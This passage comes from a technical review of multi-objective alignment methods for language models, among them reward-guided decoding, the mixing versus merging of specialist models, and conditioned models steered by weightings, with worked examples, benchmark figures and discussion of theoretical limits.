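The ranking is the same in both tests, but a single conditioned reward model isn't automatically much better than separate ones. When Lin and colleagues gave PARM Panacea's adapter, its hypervolume was 101.8, only slightly above GenARM's, so most of PARM's lead came from its own richer adapter. UniARM's new adapter reached 123.5 without the second loss, so the adapter accounts for about 70% of UniARM's gain over PARM.

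The reward models that labelled the response pairs for UniARM also scored its test responses, which is the same source of bias as in DPA's tests. Neither paper reports human ratings or scores from a separate judge.

The methods ranked in the same order when 7B reward models guided a frozen 65B Alpaca. In the 2025 test, the small-specialist version of MOD scored 96.6, GenARM 114.8 and PARM 121.7. In 2026, UniARM scored 131.8 and PARM 120.9. This suggests that the method scales well, although UniARM's lead over PARM was only half as large as with the 7B model.

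With three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), PARM's advantage over GenARM differed greatly between two tests with different models. When a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters guided Llama-2 7B, PARM's hypervolume was 82.1 and GenARM's was 44.4. In the UniARM experiments, where a 7B reward model guided a 13B model, the hypervolume was 119.2 for PARM, 97.4 for GenARM and 125.6 for UniARM. GenARM's separate reward models may combine better when each is more capable, but this is only a guess because the two tests also used different settings.

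### When nobody supplies a weighting

Sometimes no one knows the right weighting. A developer may simply want to make sure that no objective does badly. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, designed a method for this, called RMOD. It treats generation as a game in which the model tries to achieve a high weighted reward while an opponent picks the weighting that makes this hardest:

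maximise over π, minimise over w: λ × Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL(π, π₀).

V_g is a response's expected final reward on objective g, and λ sets how much reward counts relative to staying close to the reference model.

RMOD needs a value function for each objective, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. It generates text in blocks, typically of 16 tokens:

1. The reference model writes 16 candidate blocks.
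2. The value functions predict each candidate's final reward on every objective.
3. Starting from an equal weighting, a short optimisation shifts weight away from objectives with high predicted rewards and towards those with low ones.
4. RMOD keeps the candidate with the highest sum under that weighting and moves on to the next block.

Suppose one candidate block has predicted scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first block scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. The worst-case weighting puts all the weight on harmlessness, the lower score in both blocks, so the second block scores higher. A small λ keeps the weights close to equal, and a large one concentrates them on a single objective.

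Son and colleagues tested RMOD on a small Gemma model with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. On the lower-scoring objective, it earned a higher average reward than MOD, merged specialists or the same block-by-block method with equal weighting. With GPT-4o as judge, however, RMOD's worst-case win rate over the reference model was 59.1%, against 57.6% for equal weighting, a difference that could easily be chance on about a thousand prompts.

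The benefit is clearer in a five-objective test, where equal weighting sacrificed safety to improve the other objectives, while RMOD raised safety with little loss on the others. RMOD also beat equal weighting with up to ten objectives, though both methods got worse as the number grew. RMOD settles on one balance of objectives for each prompt, and a user who wants a different one can only adjust λ, so it isn't a way to cover the Pareto front.

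### Training the specialists as a mixture

Specialists that learn separately never see the text that their mixture will write. In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, addressed this with PRISM, which trains the ingredients together and then mixes them as MOD does. (They are not the group behind preference vectors.)

PRISM has one positive branch per reward and one negative branch for all of them. The negative branch learns to write responses that fail on at least one objective. All branches share a single network, and each has its own learned prefix, a few extra vectors that tell the network which branch it is running. The mixture's score for each token is

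z = w₁z₁ + … + w_m z_m − γz₋,

where zᵢ is the score from positive branch i and z₋ the score from the negative branch. Subtracting z₋ makes tokens that are typical of failures less likely. The coefficients satisfy w₁ + … + w_m − γ = 1, so the entries of w add up to slightly more than 1. This rule follows from the same KL-penalised optimum, with an extra penalty for responses that score badly on any reward.

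In each training step, the mixture generates responses. Each positive branch learns from them using its own reward, and the negative branch learns from the failed ones. The negative branch's updates change only its prefix, so the bad responses don't degrade the shared network.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with three methods that combine the rewards into one training signal. On science questions, they scored each method by averaging its rates of correct format, correct answers, and both together. PRISM scored 62.7 against 45.0 for the best rival on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only 69.3 against 68.7 on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper reports 71.3 against 63.3, but PRISM's component scores in the same table average 65.9, so its lead is closer to 2.6 points than 8. On helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM led on all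 three test sets by 0.04 to 0.15 points.

Training on text generated by the mixture, rather than by each branch separately, slightly raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark, from 34.6% to 36.2% by one measure and from 52.5% to 53.5% by another. Removing the negative branch lowered accuracy by about as much.

The evidence on steering is limited. Liang and colleagues tried three weightings, each with 0.55 on one objective and 0.25 on the other two, and each objective did best when it had the largest share. These weightings are all fairly close to equal, so they don't show what happens towards the ends of the front. The comparisons also leave out MOD, merged specialists and conditioned models, and every baseline was trained for one fixed balance.

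## Can specialists for single objectives be combined into the best compromise between them?

In theory, mixing the specialists' predictions gives the best compromise for any weighting, as long as each specialist is the exact optimum for its own reward under the same KL penalty. Trained specialists only approximate that optimum, and a good mixture can depend on probabilities so small that training barely changes them. Parameter merging has no comparable guarantee, even when each specialist is exactly optimal.

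### A compromise that neither specialist would write

In the hunting example, mixing picked "Check" because both specialists already gave that token a reasonable probability. Wang and colleagues, who developed CLP, constructed a case where the specialists don't, with one prompt and three possible responses. The responses in their case are abstract, but the hunting question fits the scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at (0.5, 0.5) |
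|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| List with legal advice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The list with advice is best at every weighting between (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), half of the range. But without a KL penalty, the ideal helpfulness specialist always writes the plain list and the ideal harmlessness specialist always refuses. Multiplying their probabilities gives zero for all three responses. Averaging them produces the plain list or the refusal with equal probability, which scores 0.5, while the list with advice scores 0.75.

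Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing specialists can't produce a new behaviour. In their test on the same problem, merged specialists also missed the best compromise, but CLP, which also trains on the weightings in between, found it.

Their conclusion about mixing is too strong once training includes a KL penalty, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third and β is 0.1. The ideal helpfulness specialist multiplies the probabilities of the plain list, the list with advice and the refusal by e¹⁰, e^7.5 and e⁰, then rescales. It writes the plain list 92.4% of the time, the list with advice 7.6% of the time and the refusal 0.004% of the time. The harmlessness specialist has the same probabilities, but with the plain list and the refusal swapped.

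At equal weighting, the list with advice gets a mixing score of √(0.076 × 0.076) = 0.076. The plain list gets √(0.924 × 0.00004) = 0.006, and so does the refusal. After the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, the mixture writes the list with advice 86% of the time, although each specialist writes it only 7.6% of the time. The same calculation for other penalties gives this table.

| β | Helpfulness specialist writes the list with advice | Helpfulness specialist refuses | Exact mixture writes the list with advice |
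|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 0.004% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 times in 100 billion | 4 times in 10⁴⁴ | almost always |
| 0 | never | never | undefined |

At β = 0.01 the exact mixture is nearly perfect, but it relies on the refusal being far rarer than an event that is itself extremely unlikely. No trained model learns such probabilities accurately. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the responses it samples, and a specialist at this optimum would produce the list with advice about once in 70 billion responses.

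Suppose that training stops when each specialist gives a probability of one in 100 million to both of the responses it doesn't favour. The plain list and the refusal then get a mixing score of √(1 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.0001, while the list with advice gets only 0.00000001. The mixture therefore writes the best response about once in 20,000 attempts. The list with advice scores highest only if, for each specialist, the square of the probability it gives to that list is larger than the probability it gives to the other specialist's favourite.

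Penalties this weak have been used in practice. Wang and colleagues used an equivalent strength of 0.01 in their summarisation experiments, with rewards scaled to run from about 0 to 1. They chose it because it was strong enough to stop the model from exploiting the rewards but weak enough to let its behaviour change visibly. However, real training usually stops well short of the ideal specialist, which leaves more probability on compromises. Summaries can also take many intermediate forms, and two specialists that differ on detail may still share many acceptable sentences. The example is a warning about objectives whose highest-scoring responses have little in common.

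Training on samples from the mixture, as Liang and colleagues do in PRISM, should help with this problem. If the mixture generates the list with advice during training, every branch gets direct evidence about its reward.

### How errors in the specialists carry over

Both CLP's and MOD's developers have proved limits on how much a mixture can lose when the specialists are imperfect. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, each specialist falls short of its own best score by at most ε, and the weighting is (1 − λ, λ). The mixture's shortfall is then at most a constant times

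ε × [(1 − λ)A^λ + λB^(1−λ) + 1/p_min²].

Here A is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the second specialist's probability to the first's. B is the largest ratio of the first's probability to the second's, and p_min is the smallest probability that either specialist gives to any response that matters. A and B are small when the specialists "cover" each other, meaning that neither gives a very low probability to a response that the other often produces. If one specialist gives zero probability to the other's most likely response, the limit is infinite and so provides no guarantee.

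In the hunting example at equal weighting, the terms with A and B add up to about 148 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01. The term with p_min is even larger. The appendix to the CLP paper gives a tighter version of that term, 4N/p_min, where N is the number of possible responses. But for ordinary text, N is enormous and any particular long response has a tiny probability. The theorem shows what makes mixing fragile, but it can't guarantee that a real mixture will work.

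Shi and colleagues prove a limit for MOD that depends on how far each specialist is from the reference model, not on how far the specialists are from each other. The mixture's loss, measured in reward divided by β, is at most

2 × exp(C) × L.

L is the largest gap, for any response, between a trained specialist's log-probability and the ideal specialist's. C is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to each specialist, trained or ideal. If the specialists are perfect, L and the loss are both zero.

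Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because the KL penalty and early stopping keep specialists close to where they started. Early stopping is the better reason, because C can be large even when the divergence penalised in training is small. The training penalty weights each response by how often the specialist writes it, while C weights each response by how often the reference model writes it. If a specialist almost never writes a response that the reference model writes a third of the time, this adds little to the training penalty but a lot to C. In the hunting example at β = 0.01, the divergence penalised in training is only 1.1, but C is about 41 and exp(C) is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

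The limit is also very loose. If β = 0.1 and every log-probability is wrong by at most 0.1, or about 10% of each probability, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.47 on the reward scale. That is more than the whole difference between the best and worst responses at equal weighting, yet the actual loss in the worst case is less than 0.0003. Mixing can be much more robust than either theorem guarantees, provided that the specialists' errors are spread evenly and not concentrated on rare responses. Both proofs also cover only complete responses, so they leave out the further error from choosing one token at a time.

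Shi and colleagues tested mixing with deliberately undertrained specialists. They tuned three copies of Mistral-7B, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopped after three passes through the data, and combined them with equal weights. A reward model then scored the responses on five qualities. With the KL penalty, the mixture averaged 59.5, the merged model 57.8 and the best single specialist 59.0. The mixture also beat the merged model with each of three other penalties, but it beat the best specialist with only one of them. On this evidence, a mixture of undertrained specialists is usable but not always better than the best of them.

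### Why the penalty matters

The kind of penalty also matters. With a KL penalty, the benefit of restoring a little probability to a response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The ideal specialist therefore keeps some probability on every response the reference model could write, and that probability reflects how good the response is. Shi and colleagues call penalties with this property barrier functions. Some other measures of distance from the reference model, such as total variation and chi-squared, lack it.

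The chi-squared penalty replaces the KL term with the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference model. In the hunting example at β = 0.04, an ideal helpfulness specialist trained with this penalty always writes the plain list, so the list with advice has exactly zero probability, as it would with no penalty. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the specialist writes the list with advice 0.2% of the time, which exact mixing can raise to 99.6%.

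Shi and colleagues prove that without a barrier function, any method that uses only the specialists and the reference model will, for some rewards, fall arbitrarily far short of the best compromise. Their simplest example has four responses and no penalty. One response scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, another scores the reverse, a third scores 0.5 on both, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Each specialist always writes the response that scores 1 on its own objective, so someone who sees only the specialists can't tell which of the other two scores 0.5 on both.

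This result is stronger than CLP's counterexample because it covers every way of combining specialists. It doesn't cover methods that also use the reward models or train further. The most common fine-tuning methods, RLHF and DPO, normally use the KL penalty, so the theorem mostly applies to unusual choices of penalty. In practice, the danger is a KL penalty so weak that the surviving probabilities are too small to learn.

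### Why merging has no such guarantee

MOD's guarantee depends only on the specialists' predictions. The result of merging also depends on their weights, which can be very different even in two networks with identical predictions.

Shi and colleagues prove that merging can miss the best compromise even with perfect specialists and a KL penalty. In their example, a two-layer network chooses between three responses. Each of three objectives gives a different response a reward of 1 and the others 0, the reference model is uniform, and β is 1. Each specialist has a 1 in its own position in both layers. Merging in proportions λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ scales each response's score by its λ in both layers, so the merged network's scores are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². The ideal scores for a weighting w are w₁, w₂ and w₃, plus any constant shared by all three.

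At a weighting of (0, 1/3, 2/3), no merging proportions λ reproduce the ideal model. With λ equal to the weighting, the merged model writes the three responses 27%, 30% and 42% of the time, while the ideal model writes them 23%, 32% and 45% of the time. Mixing the same specialists gives the ideal model exactly. The proof shows that merging isn't always optimal, but the loss in this case is modest, since the merged model still gets 87% of the ideal model's improvement over the reference model.

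Merging can do more harm in an attention layer, which multiplies two matrices, Q and K, to compute its attention scores. If we reverse the signs of both, their product stays the same, and so do the network's predictions. But if one specialist has Q and K and the other has −Q and −K, an equal merge makes both matrices zero, and the layer can't distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. At proportions of 0.8 and 0.2, Q and K each shrink to 0.6 of their size, so the attention scores shrink to 0.36 of theirs.

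Shi and colleagues compared merging with mixing on two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. The two methods did about equally well. When they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, merging did noticeably worse than mixing, although neither specialist's behaviour had changed. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to reverse the signs of whole matrices, so this example mainly shows why the shared start is necessary.

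Merging and mixing coincide exactly when only the final linear layer differs between the specialists. That layer multiplies the network's internal state h by a matrix Wᵢ to get the next-token scores. If h is the same in every specialist, then

(λ₁W₁ + … + λ_mW_m)h = λ₁W₁h + … + λ_mW_mh,

so averaging the matrices gives the same result as averaging the scores. However, a specialist that can change only its last layer can't learn much, as CLP's final-layer version showed.

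When all the layers differ, merging only approximates mixing, and the approximation is best when the specialists have changed little in training. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested the approximation directly on 38 million tokens. At one merging setting, the specialists' combined reward accounted for 93.5% of the variation in how far the merged model shifted each token's log-probability. This is good evidence that merged models can behave much as the mixing formula predicts, but an average over millions of tokens is less informative about the few tokens that decide whether a response refuses or complies.

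Keeping specialists close to their starting model also limits how much they learn. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes specialists whose capability and mutual interference grew together during training, with interference measured by the similarity of their parameter changes. The paper considers stopping training early and proposes a score equal to the two specialists' training rewards minus a penalty for interference. Unless that penalty was very large, the pair with the highest training rewards scored best. Stopping earlier reduced interference but lost too much capability.

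*LEMUR* (2026) found that merging failed even between quite similar objectives. It trained two controllers for a simulated running robot from the same initial parameters, weighting two rewards (0.6, 0.4) for one controller and (0.4, 0.6) for the other. Every merged controller, including the equal merge, earned poor returns on both rewards. These small controllers probably began from random parameters, without the long pre-training that helps language models merge, so the result shouldn't carry over directly to language models.

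Merging language models can also fail when the specialists are good at different kinds of task. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), accuracy on a coding benchmark rose as the coding specialist's share of the merge increased, but accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from about 85 to below 50. The merged model reached specialist-level accuracy only when one specialist made up nearly all of the merge. Each specialist was worse than the original model outside its own field, so averaging them also passed on their weaknesses.

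The same paper merged a model that reasons at length before answering with one that answers directly, to make a hybrid that switches between the two when told to. The merged model collapsed into a single mode. Neither ingredient had learned to switch on request, just as neither ingredient in the hunting example had learned to write a list with advice. Training the ingredients on mixtures of the objectives eased both problems, which supports Xie and colleagues' approach in Bone Soups.

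### Can weighted sums reach the whole front?

Both limits on mixing are relative to the model with the highest weighted sum. If weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front, a perfect mixture will miss it too, and so will any conditioned or per-weighting model trained on weighted sums.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that this is a fundamental limitation of steerable methods, and that reinforcement learning makes dents in the front likely because the scores depend on a network's parameters in complicated ways. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the problem in small simulated environments with a limited set of actions. Weighted-sum methods struggled to find solutions in the dents. The Tchebycheff method found several solutions on the front, but not all of it. An algorithm that tracks all undominated options found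 most of the solutions.

Zhong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for language models. Their proof that Panacea can recover the whole front has four steps:

1. Take any two models. A third model can imitate one of them with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and its average scores lie on the straight line between theirs.
2. The set of achievable scores therefore contains the line between any two of its points, so its outer edge can't have a dent.
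3. At any point on an edge without dents, we can draw a straight line that touches the edge there and leaves every achievable result on one side. The slope of that line gives a weighting for which the point is best.
4. Panacea trains on weightings drawn from the whole range. If its weighted sum, averaged over all of them, is as high as possible, it must be optimal at almost every weighting, so it recovers almost the whole front.

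The first step needs care because the proof calculates the KL penalty separately for the two outcomes of the coin toss. If we calculate it for the combined probabilities, the penalty is the same or lower, so under RLHF the random model does at least as well as the argument requires. This reasoning doesn't hold for DPO scores, which depend on the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Under DPO, the random model can score below the average of the two models it imitates.

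A weighting also doesn't determine a single model if several tie for best under it. In the fisherman's game, every division of time gives the same total, so an equal weighting doesn't determine which one to choose. The KL penalty removes such ties, because the formula for the ideal tuned model gives exactly one model per weighting.

The disagreement depends on what the model can represent. Q-learning, which the simulated experiments used, normally produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. Such a policy can't choose between actions at random, so the dents in the front remain. A language model samples its responses, so it can choose at random between two kinds of answer, but it is less certain that a small adapter can imitate any such mixture. The fronts that Zhong and colleagues measured had no obvious dents, which suggests that the limitation matters little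 for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Even so, the coin toss fills a dent only on average. If the list with advice scored (0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.75, 0.75), a model that tossed a coin between the plain list and the refusal would score higher under every weighting, with an average of (0.5, 0.5). But each user would get either a list with no warning or a refusal, and a developer might well prefer to give everyone the balanced response. The Tchebycheff method would also rank the coin toss higher if it used average scores. The developer would need to reward balance within each response, for example by using the lower of its two scores. The plain list and the refusal would then score 0, and the list with advice would score 0.4.

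## Can one conditioned model match a model trained for each weighting?

A conditioned model trains on intermediate weightings that specialists are never trained on, but it has to handle every weighting with one set of parameters. A per-weighting model uses its whole network and training run for a single weighting. The conditioned model may therefore do fairly well at every weighting but worse at each than a model trained only for that weighting.

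### The argument for separate experts

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) make a "jack-of-all-trades" argument in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*. They think a conditioned model has conflicts between weightings as well as between objectives, because an update that improves the model at (0.8, 0.2) can undo some of what it learned at (0.5, 0.5). A model trained evenly across all weightings would therefore do worse at (0.5, 0.5) than a model fine-tuned for that weighting alone.

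Li and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch of two fronts rather than measurements. A result from Lee and colleagues covers the worst case, in which a model trained on random weightings ignores the numbers in its prompt. Such a model can at best match the ideal model for the average weighting, so with two objectives sampled evenly, it treats every user as if they had asked for (0.5, 0.5). Each reward also counts only half as much against the KL penalty as it would for a specialist, so the model stays closer to the reference model. A conditioned model that only partly follows the weighting will have both faults to a lesser degree.

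Li and colleagues respond by giving different weightings different parameters. Their method, HoE (Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts), works as follows:

1. Take an existing specialist for each objective, subtract the starting model's parameters, and compress the difference into a LoRA adapter.
2. Merge the specialists' differences for one or more intermediate weightings, such as (0.5, 0.5), and compress each result into another adapter. The merging method strengthens changes that help several objectives and weakens those that conflict.
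3. Freeze the adapters and train small routers by reinforcement learning, each for one weighting. A router is a linear layer in every block of the network that sets how much each nearby adapter contributes to the current token.
4. When a user supplies a weighting, find the adapters and routers with the closest weightings and mix them in the proportions that add up to the one requested.

For example, with adapters for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), a user who wants (0.6, 0.4) gets 80% of the middle adapter and 20% of the first. Without routers, this merges the parameters of neighbouring adapters instead of those at the extremes. The routers adjust the mix from token to token. In one test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted about equally, a user asked what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup made her look like a clown. HoE drew mostly on the helpfulness adapter for "Maybe you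 could say something like", then more on the other two for the compliment that followed.

On seven pairs of objectives with Llama-2 7B, HoE's fronts dominated those of merged specialists and MOD. HoE's fronts also came close to the models trained for each weighting, which Li and colleagues treat as the upper limit but trained at only a few weightings. HoE beat Rewards-in-Context on five of the seven pairs. When Li and colleagues added one adapter for an intermediate weighting, the front improved a great deal near that weighting, but the gain shrank quickly farther away. This fits the idea that each region of the front benefits from its own parameters.

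Results were more mixed in a test with five objectives. The table shows average scores with all five objectives weighted at 0.2, and with complexity and verbosity raised to 0.33 each.

| Method | Complexity | Verbosity | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged specialists | 37.3 → 40.5 | 41.9 → 44.3 | 58.2 → 58.9 |
| MOD | 40.0 → 42.9 | 45.9 → 48.1 | 60.0 → 60.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 41.1 → 44.0 | 43.8 → 49.9 | 61.1 → 59.6 |
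| HoE | 42.8 → 43.2 | 47.5 → 49.3 | 62.1 → 62.1 |

HoE had the best average under both weightings, but its complexity and verbosity scores changed the least. Rewards-in-Context, the conditioned model, responded much more strongly to the new weighting and finished ahead on both objectives that had gained weight, though its correctness score fell by eight points.

HoE also struggled to be helpful and harmless at once. Li and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets that none of the methods had trained on, and it had the highest score in 11 of 14 tests. But when aiming for both helpfulness and harmlessness on one of these datasets, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the starting model. All seven rivals did better, including PARM, which steers a frozen model with one conditioned reward model and scored 0.95.

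The experiments don't settle the original argument because they don't test its main target, a conditioned language model trained with reinforcement learning or online DPO on random weightings. Rewards-in-Context uses supervised fine-tuning instead. HoE also needs a good specialist for every objective before it can start, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Which weightings to practise

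A conditioned model learns from whatever weightings its training happens to draw. Most of the methods that draw them at random use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. It has one setting per objective, and developers usually give them all the same value, α. At α = 1, every weighting is equally likely. Below 1, most draws fall near the corners, where one objective has nearly all the weight. Above 1, most fall near the centre. With two objectives, the effect looks like this:

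| α | Draws that give one objective more than 0.9 | Draws that give each objective 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Wang and colleagues, who developed CLP, tried the first three values when they trained a three-billion-parameter T5 to summarise Reddit posts. Methods tended to become more steerable as α fell, sometimes with a slightly worse front, as one would expect from CLP's design, since a low α moves it partway towards parameter merging. They call α = 0.3 a "narrower" distribution, but with two objectives it gathers at both ends of the range.

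The best α also depends on the task. Gupta and colleagues tried five values from 0.3 to 1.5 for MO-ODPO, their online DPO method. On dialogue, a low α left the model with two behaviours, helpful and harmless, and nothing in between. On summaries, a high α made it write much the same kind of summary at every weighting. They settled on 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries.

They don't explain the difference, but it may come from the tasks. Answering a dangerous question and refusing it are so different that a model learns both extremes easily and needs more practice on the weightings in between. Good summaries for neighbouring weightings differ much less, so a model that rarely sees an extreme weighting in training gains little by using the weighting it is given.

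With a suitable α, MO-ODPO produced a front comparable to that of five models trained separately by online DPO, which together used 2.5 times as much training compute. Gupta and colleagues trained the five at weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.25. This is a more direct test of the jack-of-all-trades argument than HoE's, because the conditioned model and the separate models share a starting model and a training method. But each separate model trained for one pass through the data and MO-ODPO for two, so the separate models might have improved with more training. Each result also comes from a single run.

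### Practising the weightings that go worst

Tuning α takes several training runs, and the weightings that need the most training may change as the model improves. MAESTRO, published by Lee and colleagues in October 2026, instead adjusts the distribution of weightings during training. It puts the weighting in the prompt as text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains the model with reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards.

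The reason for changing the distribution is that an average can hide a bad region. Suppose that 10% of weightings are hard. One model scores 8 on the easy weightings and 3 on the hard ones, and another scores 7 and 4. Training on the average prefers the first model, 7.5 to 6.7, while training on the worst case prefers the second, 4 to 3. MAESTRO therefore looks for parameters θ that do well under the least favourable distribution:

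maximise over θ, minimise over α: the average of J_w(θ) for weightings w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

J_w(θ) is the model's average weighted reward when the prompt specifies w, and α now has a separate value for each objective. MAESTRO minimises over distributions of weightings, which spreads training over nearby weightings. If it minimised over single weightings, training would jump from one worst weighting to another.

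Training starts with every αᵢ at 1 and alternates between two updates:

1. Draw eight prompts and weightings, generate responses, and score them. Then shift α towards the weightings with low scores.
2. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, generate responses, and update the language model to raise its weighted reward.

The shift in α multiplies each αᵢ by exp(−0.1gᵢ), where

gᵢ = average over the eight responses of (R − b) × (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ).

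R is a response's weighted score and b is the batch average. If responses with a lot of weight on harmlessness score badly, g is negative for harmlessness, its α rises, and later draws give it more weight. If balanced weightings score badly, every α rises and later draws move towards balanced weightings. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) each score 0.1 above the average and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.2 below it. At α = (1, 1), the expected logarithm of each weight is −1, and both values of g are −0.034. Both αs rise to about 1.003, which makes later draws slightly more balanced.

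For this update, R uses each reward's approximate rank within the batch, so an objective with a larger numerical scale can't dominate. The language model still trains on the raw rewards. Lee and colleagues call the update to α a heuristic because it doesn't follow the exact gradient of their objective.

A deeper problem is that MAESTRO defines "worst" as the lowest weighted score, rather than the largest gap between the model and the best possible model. In the earlier example of three models that score (9, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 9), the best available score is 9 at either extreme and 7 at equal weighting. Even a perfect conditioned model would score lowest in the middle, so MAESTRO would keep sampling there even though the model could not improve. Measuring the gap directly would require a model trained for each weighting, which the method is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues found far higher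 scores at the extremes than near the centre and interpret this as a sign that the sampling concentrates on real conflicts, but it could equally reflect the shape of the front.

### MAESTRO's fronts

Lee and colleagues trained every method on Llama-2 7B with the same adapter settings. The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five runs, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
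|---|---|---|---|
| Merged specialists | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly led on both dialogue pairs. Its lowest score across the weightings was also higher than any other method's, at 0.76 on harmlessness and helpfulness against 0.41 for Bone Soups, the next best. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups was much smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison slightly disadvantages Bone Soups, because Lee and colleagues left out its final step, which moves the merged model further from the reference model.

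MAESTRO's dialogue fronts were as good as or better than those of models trained separately for each weighting. A conditioned model shouldn't be able to beat a separate model that has reached its optimum, so where MAESTRO did better, the separate models had probably not reached theirs. The result shows that one conditioned model can match eleven models trained under ordinary settings, but not that it reaches the best front Llama-2 7B could achieve.

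Some of MAESTRO's advantage also comes from its prompt rather than its sampling. The prompt describes each objective in words, for instance defining harmlessness as avoiding "harmful, unsafe, or unethical content". Without these descriptions, the front lost some of its range at the extremes.

To isolate the effect of sampling, one experiment compares MAESTRO with the same model trained on three fixed distributions, with α at 0.5, 1 and 5. Of the three, α = 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. The front collapsed on that second pair, and α = 0.5 restored it. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered the same range as the α = 5 model, with somewhat better scores throughout. Gupta and colleagues also found, on the same dialogue dataset, that more training on intermediate weightings helped.

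A model can produce a short front because the rewards barely conflict. On one pair of summary rewards, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, but even the models trained separately for each weighting spread out only slightly. The two reward models ranked responses almost independently, so improving one score barely lowered the other.

### Responses that reveal their weighting

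MAESTRO changes which weightings the model practises. A method from July 2026, MI-EPO, changes what the model learns from each one. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, start from a problem with MO-ODPO: responses that it writes under different weightings often earn similar rewards, so a reader could hardly tell which weighting produced which response. (This is the group that developed UniARM.)

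They measure this with mutual information, which here means how much a response reduces uncertainty about the weighting in the prompt. It is zero if the model ignores the weighting and high if every weighting produces distinctive responses.

At each training step, MI-EPO draws two weightings, w⁺ and w⁻, and generates two responses with w⁺ in the prompt. It then minimises a loss with two parts. One part compares the two responses on each objective and adds up the DPO losses in the proportions of w⁺. The other part is

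−log σ( β_w log[π(y|w⁺)/π₀(y|w⁺)] − β_w log[π(y|w⁻)/π₀(y|w⁻)] ),

averaged over the two responses. Here π(y|w) is the probability of response y when the prompt contains w, and π₀ is the same probability under the reference model. This second part falls when the response becomes less probable under the weighting that did not produce it. For example, if the model answers the hunting question with a plain list at (0.8, 0.2), training makes that list less probable at (0.2, 0.8). The update changes only the probability under w⁻, which keeps the model from overfitting to its own responses.

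A model could satisfy the second part with distinctive but inappropriate responses, such as by starting every response for users who prioritize harmlessness with the same odd phrase. The reward comparisons in the first part therefore have to teach it which responses suit each weighting. The second part also pushes the model to respond differently to weightings such as 0.80 and 0.78, for which the best response may well be the same. Xie and colleagues limit this effect by setting β_w to 0.01, a tenth of the coefficient in the DPO part.

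The table compares the methods on two objectives using Alpaca-7B and on three using Qwen3-8B. Spread measures how much rewards vary between responses to the same weighting, so a lower spread means more consistent control.

| Method | Hypervolume, two objectives | Spread, two objectives | Hypervolume, three objectives | Spread, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged specialists | 1.19 | 0.64 | 1.82 | 0.36 |
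| Rewards-in-Context | 1.13 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.62 | 3.12 | 0.47 |
| MI-EPO | 2.70 | 0.29 | 5.84 | 0.44 |

MI-EPO's hypervolume was 75% higher than MO-ODPO's with two objectives and 87% higher with three, equivalent to gains of roughly 32% and 23% along each axis. With Qwen3-8B on helpfulness and harmlessness alone, however, the gain was only 18%, from 1.68 to 1.98. Merged specialists gave the most consistent rewards on three objectives, perhaps because merging fixes the parameters for a weighting and doesn't depend on how well the model follows the weighting in its prompt.

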